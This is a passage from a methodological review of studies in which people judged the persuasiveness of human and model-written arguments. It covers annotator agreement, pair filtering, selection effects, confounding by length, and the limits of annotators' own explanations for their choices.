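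Toledo and colleagues had 15 to 17 annotators judge each pair. After they removed unreliable annotators, the average kappa was 0.42 over about 14,000 pairs. They then kept only the 9,100 pairs in which at least 70% of annotators chose the same argument, and other researchers usually use this smaller set. They asked annotators which argument "most people" would have preferred, and people may agree more when predicting others' preferences than when reporting their own.

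In the same project, annotators also judged arguments one at a time, by saying whether they would recommend each to a friend who was preparing a speech. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.10. This is some of the most direct evidence that people agree more when they compare arguments than when they judge them singly, but it overstates the advantage of comparison, because the researchers excluded the closest pairs. They only paired arguments whose single scores were at least 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparisons were stable over time. When the researchers had 500 pairs judged again a few months later, the share of votes for each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share.

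Both IBM groups also tested for cycles in sets of three arguments where annotators had compared every pair. Preferences were transitive in 96.2% of 892 such sets in Toledo and colleagues' data and in 99% of 1,899 in Gleize and colleagues'. Coin tosses would give 75%, since two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle. These results support the idea that convincingness puts arguments in a nearly consistent order, and neither group had removed pairs for forming cycles. But both had avoided or dropped the pairs most likely to form them. Toledo and colleagues avoided close pairs from the start, and Gleize and colleagues dropped any pair on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed.

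Gleize and colleagues asked their in-house expert annotators what usually decided a choice between sentences of similar length and writing style. The experts named the source's reliability as an important factor, including its expertise and whether it had an interest in the matter. They also mentioned how specific and complete the information was, so detail still mattered when both sentences were about equally long.

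The IBM arguments were matched for length and limited to 36 words, so the results apply to short statements and can't show how much credit a longer argument deserves for what it adds. A second good reason takes more words, and 36 words leave little room for reasoning in several steps. The matched pairs are still a better starting point than the web debates for comparing other qualities. *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024) used 400 of the matched pairs, partly because their lengths were comparable, and had language models choose the better argument and justify the choice.

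## Model-written climate arguments, each pair judged by ten people

The reasons people give for preferring an argument can't establish why they prefer it, because a text with more facts is often also longer and better written. Another approach is to have a language model argue for the same claim in several styles and see which style people prefer. Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, using arguments that climate change is real.

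The arguments came from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Breum and colleagues took the argument styles from a list of nine "social dimensions", or kinds of intent a message can convey: knowledge, trust, support, status, similarity, identity, power, fun and conflict. Each style had its own instruction. For knowledge, they told the model to be logical and use facts; for support, to offer emotional aid and encouragement; for status, to show the reader admiration; and for conflict, to argue as if angry. For the baseline, they asked for a persuasive argument without naming a style.

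According to a separate program that detects these dimensions, the instructions worked for every style except power. The researchers therefore left power out of the human study, which compared eight styles and the baseline.

### Ten judgments per pair

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two arguments side by side, in random order, and chose the more convincing one. The nine conditions can be paired in 36 ways, and the researchers created five pairs of arguments for each, for a total of 180. Ten people judged each pair. The arguments appeared as images, which made it harder for workers to use a program to do the task.

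To catch careless workers, the researchers added 10% more pairs, in which a baseline argument faced a control argument that looked similar but was clearly weak or invalid. They discarded the work of anyone who failed more than a quarter of these pairs or never saw one, excluding 16 people. This method is fairer to people with unusual tastes than rating workers by how often they agree with each other, because someone who likes angry arguments can still recognise an invalid one. But workers only had to judge ten pairs, and someone who stopped there would have seen about one control, so a person clicking at random had an even chance of passing.

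The remaining 2,016 annotations had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. If workers chose left and right equally often, this means two of them agreed about 76% of the time. For comparison, a panel of ten that splits 9–1 has raw agreement of 80%, and one that splits 8–2 has 64%. (The total is more than the 1,800 judgments that 180 pairs require, so it may include the control pairs, which would raise kappa a little.)

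The kappa of 0.52 is higher than the 0.42 for IBM's length-matched arguments, probably in part because the climate arguments differed so much in style. People can choose more easily between a factual text and an angry one than between two similar texts. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which studied long answers written by AI systems, found that people agreed substantially more when they compared three systems of clearly different quality than when they compared six, some of which were close in quality.

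### Facts came first

Breum and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the styles. The table also shows the model's estimate of how often people would prefer a knowledge argument to each of the others, and how the styles ranked with a simulated sceptic.

| Style | Rank with people | Expected to choose knowledge over it | Rank with the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | – | 4 |
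| Baseline | 2 | 82% | 7 |
| Status | 3 | 85% | 3 |
| Trust | 4 | 85% | 1 |
| Support | 5 | 93% | 2 |
| Identity | 6 | 97% | 8 |
| Similarity | 7 | 98% | 6 |
| Conflict | 8 | 100% | 9 |
| Fun | 9 | 100% | 5 |

Knowledge clearly ranked first. The baseline probably came second because its texts were very similar to the knowledge texts (0.95 on a measure where 1 is identical, compared with 0.60 to 0.77 for the other styles). Llama 2 seems to have written mostly factual arguments when the prompt asked only for persuasion. The gaps just below the baseline were small, and status had only an estimated 51% chance of beating trust.

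The prompts changed the content of the arguments as well as their tone. The instruction for similarity was to "only highlight our shared interests, motivations, and outlooks", which leaves little room for evidence. Similarity may have ranked low because readers wanted evidence, not because they disliked the appeal to common ground.

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) separates tone from content better by changing the emotional intensity of arguments while preserving their meaning. In over half of cases the change didn't affect people's judgments, and when it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt. A factual argument with a warmer tone might therefore have done at least as well as the plain knowledge texts. Breum and colleagues didn't test this, because each of their prompts asked for only one style.

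### How the simulated sceptic differed

Llama 2 was also instructed to play the climate change sceptic. It opened with "Climate change is a hoax", received one argument, replied, and then had to answer yes or no when asked whether it was now convinced. The researchers ran 100 dialogues for each style at each of three levels of stubbornness.

At the middle level, trust and support arguments succeeded more than half the time and status arguments about 40% of the time. Knowledge arguments came fourth and did noticeably worse against the most stubborn sceptic. The same four styles were at the top of both rankings, but people put much more weight on facts. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.62 across the eight styles and 0.38 if the baseline is included. Neither figure is precise, because there are so few items.

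The two tasks also differed, because the sceptic responded to a single argument, while people compared two and never said whether either had changed their own view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models and people on the same individual arguments. It used Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed "their" view. Their judgments agreed only slightly with those of the real posters, with a kappa between 0.08 and 0.18. A simulated reader can therefore favour broadly the same kinds of argument as people and still predict poorly which particular argument will work.

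### Showing people only the arguments that had worked

Annotators in the climate study saw only arguments that had already convinced the sceptic. Most trust arguments passed this test, but conflict arguments passed less often than the baseline. The annotators therefore compared fairly typical trust arguments with unusually successful conflict arguments.

If the sceptic's answers track quality, this selection makes the weak styles look better than they are, and the true gap between knowledge and conflict is larger than the measured one. If the answers have little to do with what persuades people, as the results of Chen and colleagues suggest, the selection matters less. It could also have changed the mix of arguments within a style. For example, the knowledge arguments that passed may have been the warmer ones, given how well trust and support did with the sceptic.

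Breum and colleagues selected arguments this way to make the comparison between people and the sceptic fair, and they list the selection as a limitation. They did not test how much it affected their results, which would have required asking people to judge some of the failed arguments too.

### Dropping the contested pairs

The published ranking uses only pairs on which at least 80% of annotators agreed. Breum and colleagues cite data quality as the reason, which makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness. But *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that treating disagreement as noise assumes each item has one true answer.

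*PADMÉ* (2026), a paper on testing programs that evaluate AI agents, has some evidence on whether people disagree about pairs only because the pairs are hard to judge. Annotators rated how sure they were of each choice. Agreement (alpha) was 0.545 on pairs where all three annotators were certain and 0.270 on the rest, so doubt explains some of the disagreement. But when language models filtered out pairs on which people had split, the annotators were no more confident about the pairs that remained, so people can evidently be sure of their choices and still disagree.

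Dropping contested pairs also exaggerates the differences between styles. Suppose five pairs each set a status argument against a trust argument, and the status argument wins 9–1, 8–2 and 6–4, ties 5–5 and loses 4–6. Status gets 32 of the 50 votes, or 64%. An 80% threshold keeps only the first two pairs, where status gets 17 of the 20 votes, or 85%. The threshold can also reverse a result. If status won four pairs by 7–3 and lost one by 1–9, only the loss would remain.

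Some of the pairs that are kept will have a clear winner only by chance. When readers in general are evenly divided over a pair, a panel of ten will still split 8–2 or wider about 11% of the time. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too high as estimates for all pairs.

Breum and colleagues checked how the threshold affected the order by recalculating the ranking at thresholds from 50%, which keeps every pair, to 90%. As the threshold increased, the baseline fell in the ranking and trust rose, but the order otherwise hardly changed. Most pairs had unanimous or nearly unanimous votes, so raising the threshold removed fewer contested pairs than it would in many studies. This is good evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on the threshold, but it isn't evidence about the size of the gaps.

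A stable ranking is also less impressive when the items are far apart. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) ranked six language models twice, once by crowd workers' choices and once by experts' choices. The rankings were identical, although the two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous. Jha estimates an 86% probability that at least one model would have changed places if there had been ten models spread over the same range. By the same reasoning, knowledge looks secure in first place, but the order of status and trust is little better than a guess. Jha's result also suggests that different annotators might have chosen the other argument even in the unanimous climate pairs.

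### The more persuasive styles were longer

The most persuasive styles also tended to produce the longest arguments. People seemed to favour longer texts in the web debates, and if they did here too, the ranking of styles partly reflects length.

Breum and colleagues checked the effect of length only on the sceptic's answers. Within each style, successful arguments were slightly longer on average, particularly against the most stubborn sceptic. The researchers did not test whether people chose the longer of two texts, so their check doesn't show how much of the human preference for knowledge is due to length. Giving every style the same word limit would have helped to separate the two.

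Even then, length and facts would be hard to separate completely, because stating more facts takes more words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether the persuader was an AI or a person. Each claim may add something, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a given reader, or people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The data fit all three explanations, but only in the third would people be using the number of claims as a shortcut.

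### The same dimensions on a debate forum

Monti, Aiello and colleagues had already looked for the same dimensions in 3.7 million comments on Change My View, in *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022). The odds of conveying knowledge were 119% higher for comments that earned a delta than for the rest. Similarity and trust came next, at 80% and 65%, and the dimensions still mattered after the researchers accounted for length. This supports the climate study's finding that knowledge ranked first, but similarity ranked near the bottom in that study. Breum and colleagues suggest that their model couldn't point to real common ground because it had no information about the reader.

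In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025, reposted 2026) applied the dimensions to human and model-written replies on the forum. They had three models answer the posts without specifying a style. Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. The model replies had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge than human comments that had earned a delta.

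They then showed annotators 100 posts, each with a successful human comment and a reply from GPT-3.5-turbo, and asked which was more likely to change the poster's view. Three people judged each case, and the majority chose the model's reply in 83% of cases. Agreement between annotators was 0.79 (alpha). The sample had four equal groups, defined by whether the human comment conveyed knowledge or trust and whether the model's reply conveyed trust alone or both. Annotators preferred the model's replies at about the same rate in all four groups.

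This result is weak evidence against the climate ranking. If knowledge were decisive, human comments that conveyed it should have done better against replies that offered only trust. The evidence is weak because each group had only 25 cases and the model's replies may have won on fluency or polish, in which case conveying knowledge or trust would have made little difference. Annotators' own opinions also influenced their judgments. In 42 cases the majority agreed with only one of the two replies, and in 37 of these they also chose it as the more persuasive. The climate study had less of this problem because both arguments in a pair took the same side.

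### What could depend on Llama 2

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. Fun and conflict could have ranked low because it wrote jokes or anger badly. It also failed to produce a distinct "power" style, which shows that it couldn't follow every instruction. The baseline's second place depends on what Llama 2 writes by default, and the differences in length between styles may also be specific to that model. The sceptic's ranking is the most fragile result, because Llama 2 both wrote the arguments and judged them.

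The preference for facts is less likely to be specific to Llama 2. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested newer models, including GPT-4.5, on political issues and measured attitude change. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best of eight strategies, moving people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. With this prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others, so knowledge arguments might have an even bigger lead if a newer model wrote them. But the claims may be false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and Breum and colleagues did not check Llama 2's claims.

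The evidence on style is mixed. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of conversations between people and a model, participants rated 50% of the messages that used personal stories as persuasive, compared with 34% of those that appealed to logic. The climate study also covered only one topic, on which the scientific evidence is strong and easy to cite. Facts may matter less in a dispute about values.

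## Judging which text uses more persuasive language

In the climate study, changing an argument's style also changed its content. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had language models rewrite existing texts, which changed the content less. Annotators judged whether each original or its rewrite used more persuasive language. The resulting dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, has 2,697 pairs.

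The originals are 75 to 300 characters long and come from five collections: news excerpts with propaganda techniques, clickbait headlines from Twitter, comments from Change My View, statements from US presidential debates, and messages from an experiment in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. The researchers picked texts that already showed some sign of persuasion, so that a model could make them either more or less persuasive. GPT-4 wrote half of the rewrites, Llama 3 a third, and Mixtral, a smaller open model, the rest. Half of the prompts asked for a more persuasive version and half for a less persuasive one, always at about the original length. The prompts also suggested devices to use, such as emotional appeals, loaded language and exaggeration.

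### Grading the difference

Three annotators judged each pair. Each picked the text with the more persuasive language and said whether it was marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive. "Marginally" was for cases where they could barely choose, and "heavily" was for large differences they could clearly explain. They had no neutral option, because the researchers wanted to know which way people leaned even on close pairs.

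The grades become scores of 1, 2 and 3, with a plus or minus sign to show which text the annotator chose. In the examples below, all from the dataset, a plus means the annotator judged that the rewrite used more persuasive language.

| Source | Prompt asked for | What the rewrite changed | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headline | More | A headline about "paw-ternity leave" at a brewery now opens with "Get paid to pamper your new pup!" | +2, +3, +3 |
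| Charity message | More | A "non-profit organization" becomes a "noble, non-profit entity" | +2, +3, +3 |
| Change My View | More | A claim about racial bias in sentencing gains the words "sadly" and "research suggests" | +1, +2, +2 |
| Presidential debate | Less | A strong economy goes from "very important" to "could be significant" | −2, −3, −3 |
| News excerpt | Less | A joke about the Republican Party taking a nap becomes a remark about "dormancy" | −3, −3, −3 |

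Across the dataset, 30% of the votes were marginal, 37% moderate and 32% heavy.

Grades preserve information that a plain forced choice loses, because most guesses should end up as +1 or −1. But they also bring back personal thresholds, because each annotator has to decide where "moderately" ends and "heavily" begins. The three people who judged the brewery headline may have seen the same difference and labelled it differently. The wording of the scale also mixes the size of a difference with the annotator's certainty about it.

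Pauli and colleagues averaged the three votes to get one score per pair. An average near zero is ambiguous, as these two invented sets of votes show:

| | Votes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | +1, +1, −1 | +0.33 |
| Pair 2 | +3, +1, −3 | +0.33 |

Nobody saw much difference between the texts in pair 1. In pair 2, two annotators saw a large difference but disagreed about which text used more persuasive language.

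The researchers separated these cases by counting a pair as agreed if all three annotators chose the same text or if all three votes were marginal. Pair 1 meets this rule and pair 2 doesn't. The rule is a little strict, since votes of +1, +1 and −2 count as high disagreement. A pair with a mean of exactly zero always counts as high disagreement, because three marginal votes can't add up to zero.

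The researchers trained a program to predict the mean score of new pairs, and its predictions correlated with the annotators' means at 0.845. They used it to compare five language models on 200 new texts. All five tended to reduce persuasive language when the prompt asked only for a paraphrase, but Llama 3 tended to increase it when told to act as a tabloid journalist. The predicted scores have the same ambiguity as the annotators' means, because a score near zero could mean that a rewrite changed little or that readers would disagree strongly about it.

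### A question about style

Under the instructions, annotators had to judge whether the wording showed an attempt to influence the reader, not "whether the persuasion is successful on you". They also had to ignore grammar and spelling, so "cuhz", which put off a worker in the web debates, should not have affected their judgments.

An annotator could therefore find the headline about pampering a pup silly, feel no urge to click on it, and still correctly choose it as the one with more persuasive language. Judging persuasive language differs from choosing the more convincing argument, as workers did in the climate study, and differs even more from measuring attitude change.

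The question also doesn't measure whether a text is sound. The instructions listed fear, guilt, name-calling, exaggeration and logical fallacies among the techniques of persuasion, so an annotator who spotted a fallacy had a reason to choose the text that contained it. Of the two speed limit arguments, annotators would probably choose the one with the false promise that no child will be run over again.

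Some of the differences between the texts suggest that more persuasive language can be less accurate. Words typical of the less persuasive versions included "might", "potentially" and "it seems", while those typical of the more persuasive versions included "must", "truly" and "shocking". Hedges often make a claim more accurate, so a text could be judged less persuasive because of the words that make it more careful.

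Rewriting can also add claims. In the sentencing example, the original comment mentioned no research, but Llama 3 added that "research suggests" the bias exists. The claim may well be true, but the annotators saw the texts without context and nobody asked them to check it. Pauli and colleagues did not look for invented content in the rewrites, and they warn that models may add some when making a text more persuasive.

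Persuasive language can also fail to persuade. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, studied 1,017 of the charity conversations that supplied texts for Persuasive-Pairs. They had three language models label the persuaders' messages using a list of 41 strategies, then checked who had donated. People gave money in 32.7% of the 104 conversations where the main model found an attempt to induce guilt, compared with 56.0% of the others. In a typical guilt message, the persuader said that children were dying of hunger every minute and asked whether the other person didn't want to help stop it.

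This doesn't prove that guilt put people off, because persuaders may have turned to it when they sensed a refusal coming. After Petrova and colleagues accounted for how positive and interested the other person sounded, the odds of a donation were still 40% lower with guilt. The labels are also unreliable. Only 16 conversations had guilt labels from all three models, although each model's labels gave a gap of about 23 percentage points. Even if guilt backfires, annotators following the Persuasive-Pairs instructions should still count it as persuasive language.

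### Where the annotators agreed

The annotators' agreement on the six-point scale was 0.61 (alpha). This isn't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.52 in the climate study, because annotators here had to agree on the size of a difference as well as its direction. If alpha measures disagreement by the distance between two scores, it counts votes of +1 and −1 as the same amount of disagreement as votes of +1 and +3, although the annotators chose different texts only in the first case.

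Agreement was highest on headlines and charity messages. For all three models, it was higher when the prompt had asked for less persuasive language than for more. Pauli and colleagues also compared the majority's choice with the text meant to be more persuasive. When the prompt had asked for less persuasion, the two matched well for every model and every source, with kappas in the ranges usually called "substantial" or "almost perfect". When it had asked for more, the match was worse for every model and most sources. On the Change My View comments, it was no better than chance, which means the majority chose the original about as often as the rewrite.

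The researchers suggest that these comments were harder for both models and annotators because they contain more jargon. Another possible reason is that the models had little room for improvement. The comments came from people trying to change someone's mind, and the researchers used only those with a score above 10 from the forum's users.

The models' default behaviour probably mattered too. When annotators judged a batch of plain paraphrases by Llama 3, they found the originals more persuasive by an average of 1.13 points. This tendency to make text less persuasive helps when a model is prompted for less persuasive language and hinders when it is prompted for more.

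The annotators can agree with one another even when their majority judgment doesn't match the prompt. All three could have preferred the original comment because the rewrite was flat. Their judgments would then be reliable, and the model would have failed at its task.

Length could explain some of the choices. The models tended to write shorter texts when reducing persuasion and slightly longer ones when increasing it, even though they were told to keep the length similar. But the difference in length had a correlation of only 0.388 with the annotators' scores, compared with 0.845 for the trained program, so the annotators were responding to much more than length.

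### Choosing annotators who agree

Pauli and colleagues recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Annotators needed a bachelor's degree in the arts or humanities, because the researchers assumed these graduates would have practice analysing texts. They also had to be native English speakers in the UK or US with a good record on the site. They worked in batches of 90 pairs and started with four practice examples with feedback.

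Each batch also included seven check questions. Two asked for a specific answer, to test attention, and five were pairs on which people had agreed strongly in a pilot study. The researchers rejected an annotator's batch if the annotator made more than one mistake on these questions or had a kappa of 0.2 or lower with the others who judged the batch. They had 15.9% of the annotations redone.

The check questions alone should catch almost everyone who clicks at random. Such a person has a one-in-six chance of passing each attention question and an even chance of passing each of the others, so they would pass them all about once in 70 tries. The kappa rule therefore mostly affects people who lost concentration between the checks and careful readers with unusual views. The competence ratings in the web debates also penalised such readers.

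Rejecting these people raises the agreement that the researchers later report. For a rough idea of the size of this effect, suppose that 16% of the original annotators were unsuitable, that two suitable annotators agree at 0.61, and that any two annotators agree at 0.10 if at least one is unsuitable. Two annotators drawn at random would both be suitable 0.84 × 0.84 = 71% of the time, so average agreement without the screening would be about

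0.71 × 0.61 + 0.29 × 0.10 = 0.46

Some of the rejected annotators may have failed only the check questions, which would make the effect of the kappa rule smaller. But the 15.9% understates how selective the process was, because the researchers sent rejected batches to a list of high-performing annotators and, once the list was long enough, sent those annotators all the remaining batches too.

This method keeps every pair, including contested ones, but changes who judges them. Only 18 people contributed to the final dataset, and one of them completed 24 of its roughly 30 batches of 90 pairs. That person's vote makes up a third of the score on about 80% of the pairs. The agreement score of 0.61 is good evidence that a small group of similar, trained readers can apply the definition consistently, but it doesn't show how much a random sample of the public would agree.

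There is still a good case for these rules. The researchers wanted to measure a style they had defined in advance, so annotators could be wrong by misunderstanding the definition, which can't happen when people only report their own reactions. The minimum kappa of 0.2 is also fairly low and allows annotators to disagree on many pairs. Careless answers would have made the trained program worse without adding any information about persuasive language.

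The rules for rejecting annotators would be much harder to justify in a study of which texts the public finds persuasive, because the public includes unusual readers. In either case, researchers can report agreement before and after applying the rules, much as Wang and colleagues did when they filtered individual judgments.

### A clear average despite low agreement

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) used a similar format to test whether models write differently to women and men. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in gender, such as a request for a message asking "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. GPT-4o rated how the two resulting texts differed on 19 qualities, each on a scale from −3 to 3. It generally rated the texts for women as warmer and more emotional, and those for men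 as more direct and practical. For example, when Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother about learning a language together, it called the idea a "game-changer" for their careers, while its message to a sister mentioned quality time.

The researchers then asked people to compare Llama 3.3's texts. Annotators judged which text sounded warmer, more emotional, more caring or more focused on togetherness, and which sounded more practical, more direct or more focused on facts and goals. For either question, they could answer "the same". Seven volunteers judged 150 pairs of messages, with two people per pair, and 11 paid workers judged 140 pairs of political arguments, with three per pair. As in Persuasive-Pairs, their instructions were to judge the language and not its effect on them.

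On average, people chose the texts for women as warmer and those for men as more practical, and both differences were statistically significant. But agreement on individual pairs was very low. The paper gives a range for alpha of 0.09 to "20.2", but alpha can't exceed 1, so the upper figure must be a misprint, probably for about 0.20.

A significant average and low agreement are compatible because they answer different questions. The significance test asks whether the choices lean one way overall, and alpha asks whether annotators agree about which pairs lean which way. Suppose that for every pair of messages, each annotator has a 40% chance of calling the one for a woman warmer, a 25% chance of choosing the one for a man, and a 35% chance of saying they are the same. Counting these answers as +1, −1 and 0, the average is

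0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15

With 150 pairs and two annotators each, there are 300 answers and the standard error of the average is about 0.046. The result is more than three standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But alpha would be about zero, because one annotator's answer on a pair gives no information about the other's beyond the general tendency. (Recording the answers as "text A" or "text B" would hardly help, since agreement would still be only about 0.02.)

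The low agreement therefore doesn't undermine the finding that Llama 3.3's texts differ on average. But it does make one annotator's label for a particular message unreliable, and a program trained to predict those labels would have little to learn from. The significance test also doesn't show whether the difference is large, because with enough pairs even a tiny average difference would be significant.

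The low alpha has several possible causes. The texts in a pair were often very similar, because the prompts differed by one word and nobody had told the model to change its style. In Persuasive-Pairs, the models had explicit instructions to make the texts differ. The questions also combined several qualities, so one annotator could choose the more caring message and another the one that expressed more togetherness. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues also do not describe a minimum agreement rule like the one in the earlier study.

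The annotators could also often tell which argument was for women, so their own stereotypes could have influenced their answers. Words that identify a gender appeared in 98% of the arguments written for women and 73% of those written for men. The researchers tested for this influence by replacing gendered words with neutral ones, but the judge in that test was a language model, and its judgments barely changed. Stereotypes are less of a concern for the messages, because only 11% to 13% of them contained such words.

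In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) also found low agreement but a clear overall result. They staged 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine systems built on three language models. For each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, seven people judged which debater's arguments were more persuasive. Alpha was only 0.188, but each debater's place in the ranking was based on 882 judgments, and all nine systems ranked above all 13 students.

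When Robinson and colleagues used formal rules of debate to decide who had won, the systems did substantially worse and the students were competitive with them. Under these rules, a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. The two rankings measure different things, but the formal one isn't a pure measure of sound argument either, because a debater who concedes readily will often lose even with good arguments.

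## Why one AI-written justification persuades more than another

In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) had nine language models choose the better of two arguments and justify the choice. The researchers then showed people pairs of these justifications and asked which was more persuasive. Both justifications in a pair defended the same choice, so people didn't have to decide which argument should have won.

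In one example, both arguments opposed a ban on gambling. One proposed educating young people about the harms instead, and the other said that people don't really get addicted and just enjoy it. The models chose the argument for education. Here are three of their justifications, from least to most persuasive:

| Model | Why it chose the argument for education |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | It offers a more effective and practical solution |
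| GPT-4 | It is proactive, and focuses on education and prevention instead of a ban |
| Llama 2 70B | It is comprehensive, while the other argument downplays addiction and may alienate informed readers |

Only Llama 2 70B's justification explained what was wrong with the rejected argument. Elaraby and colleagues call this feature "contrast", and it had the strongest association with persuasiveness of the features they studied. Length can't explain why GPT-4's justification ranked second here, because it was slightly longer than the top-ranked one.

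### From 400 pairs of arguments to 204 comparisons

The arguments came from the IBM collection of length-matched pairs. Elaraby and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all nine models chose the argument IBM's annotators had preferred.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Pairs of arguments sampled | 400 |
| Pairs on which the three most accurate models chose the annotators' favourite | 207 |
| Pairs on which all seven models trained to follow instructions did | 98 |
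| Pairs on which all nine models did | 30 |
| Justifications (nine per pair) | 270 |
| Possible comparisons (36 per pair) | 1,080 |
| Random third of these | 360 |
| Comparisons left after removing unusable justifications | 204 |

The filter makes the comparison fair, but much of the loss came from two weak models, both versions of Llama 2 without training to follow instructions. Including them cut the number of pairs from 98 to 30. If both had guessed at random, they would both have agreed with the annotators on a quarter of the 98 pairs, or about 25, so they did little better than guessing. Their justifications then consistently failed a basic check for being coherent and doing more than repeating the argument, and the researchers left both models out of the ranking, even though including them in the filter had limited which arguments the study could use.

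Pairs on which several models agree probably also tend to have one clearly weaker argument. A weak argument is easier to refute, so contrasting the chosen argument with the rejected one may help more in these pairs than in closer ones.

### Agreement when the differences were obvious

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each comparison. They could call the two justifications equally persuasive, and they had to explain each choice in one or two sentences.

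The researchers first tested their instructions on ten pairs of justifications. The workers agreed perfectly on the five pairs that differed greatly in length and detail. On the other five, which were similar in length, their agreement (alpha) was 0.55. Alpha was 0.64 for all ten pairs and 0.56 for the final set.

The researchers included some easy, lopsided pairs to check that the workers understood the task, and perfect agreement on those pairs suggests that they did. It is poor evidence that the workers agreed about the quality of the reasoning, because they could all have just picked the longer text. Without that cue, agreement fell to about the level in the climate study.

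The trial had only five similar pairs, though. If three workers judged each, one worker dissenting on two of the pairs would give an alpha of roughly 0.55. The final justifications weren't matched for length either, so some of those comparisons must also have had an obvious difference. Separate agreement figures for pairs of similar and different lengths would show how much that mattered, but the paper gives only an overall figure.

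### What the persuasive justifications had in common

Llama 2 70B ranked first, followed by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two sizes of the open model Vicuna, and the two smaller chat versions of Llama 2. All of these models are from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking can't show which current model would do best. It is also based on only 204 comparisons, with each model appearing in about 58 and each justification in only two.

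The models' order is safer to use than the numbers behind it. Llama 2 70B has an average rank of 7.00 with a standard deviation of 1.09, on a scale that supposedly ends at 7. An average of 7 on that scale would require every rank to be 7, with a standard deviation of 0, so the paper must have calculated or described the ranks differently somewhere.

In a second set of IBM arguments, GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's choices matched the annotators' preferences less closely than the Vicuna models' choices did, but GPT-4, as the judge, ranked the GPT models' justifications higher. A persuasive justification is therefore weak evidence that the choice behind it was right.

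To find out what made justifications persuasive, the researchers had workers label each one for contrast and for novelty (information or a perspective that wasn't in the arguments). They then trained a program to predict a justification's rank from these two labels and its length. Contrast contributed most to the predictions, followed by length and then novelty. Both contrast and novelty were more common in the more persuasive justifications, but among justifications within 20% of each other in length, this was true only of contrast.

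This is reasonable evidence that contrast matters, but it has two weaknesses. First, workers agreed much more about contrast (alpha of 0.82) than about novelty (0.31). Inconsistent labels make any association look weaker, so novelty may matter more than it seems to. Second, contrast was closely tied to particular models. Llama 2 70B consistently refuted the rejected argument and GPT-4 usually did, while most justifications from the other models didn't. If Llama 2 70B also wrote more fluently, some of the effect of its fluency would have been attributed to contrast.

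The researchers then added contrast deliberately by asking the smallest Llama 2 chat model for two sentences in favour of its choice and two against the alternative. Its average rank rose from 4.31 to 6.65, but GPT-4 did the judging. The new prompt also made the justifications longer as well as more contrastive, so the experiment can't separate the effect of contrast from that of length.

One of the new justifications also got the arguments wrong. The model had chosen an argument that research on self-driving cars would lead to breakthroughs in other fields. The rejected argument was that self-driving vehicles would be safer and that relatively few people would lose their jobs. The new justification described the rejected argument as a warning about job losses and used the point about safety to support the chosen one. A reader who didn't look back at the arguments could easily miss these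 errors.

### Whether people know why they chose

Elaraby and colleagues collected written explanations to make the workers think carefully, and do not report analysing the explanations. Sorting them into classes, as Habernal and Gurevych did with their seventeen kinds of reason, would have shown only what the workers believed had influenced them, not whether contrast or length actually had.

The classic evidence that such beliefs can be wrong comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no.

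The order of two texts can also affect which one people choose, as with the answers on Stack Exchange, but few annotators would say they chose a text because they read it last.

People can also say that something influenced them when it had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an emotional scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some read the original, and others read versions without a description of a messy crib, a description of a baby, or both. Removing the descriptions didn't detectably change the emotional impact that students reported. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read that description predicted it would have increased the impact too.

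Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer the causes of their judgments from what seems plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than observing them. An annotator who writes that an argument won because of its statistics may be doing the same, since people generally expect statistics to make an argument convincing.

Even the direction of cause and effect can be hard to report. In another of their experiments, students watched a teacher with a European accent behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked the accent more and said it made them like the teacher less. The accent was essentially the same in both versions, so their dislike of the teacher must have affected how they heard it. Similarly, someone might find an argument convincing for other reasons, then see it as clear and say they chose it for its clarity.

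### How much these experiments prove

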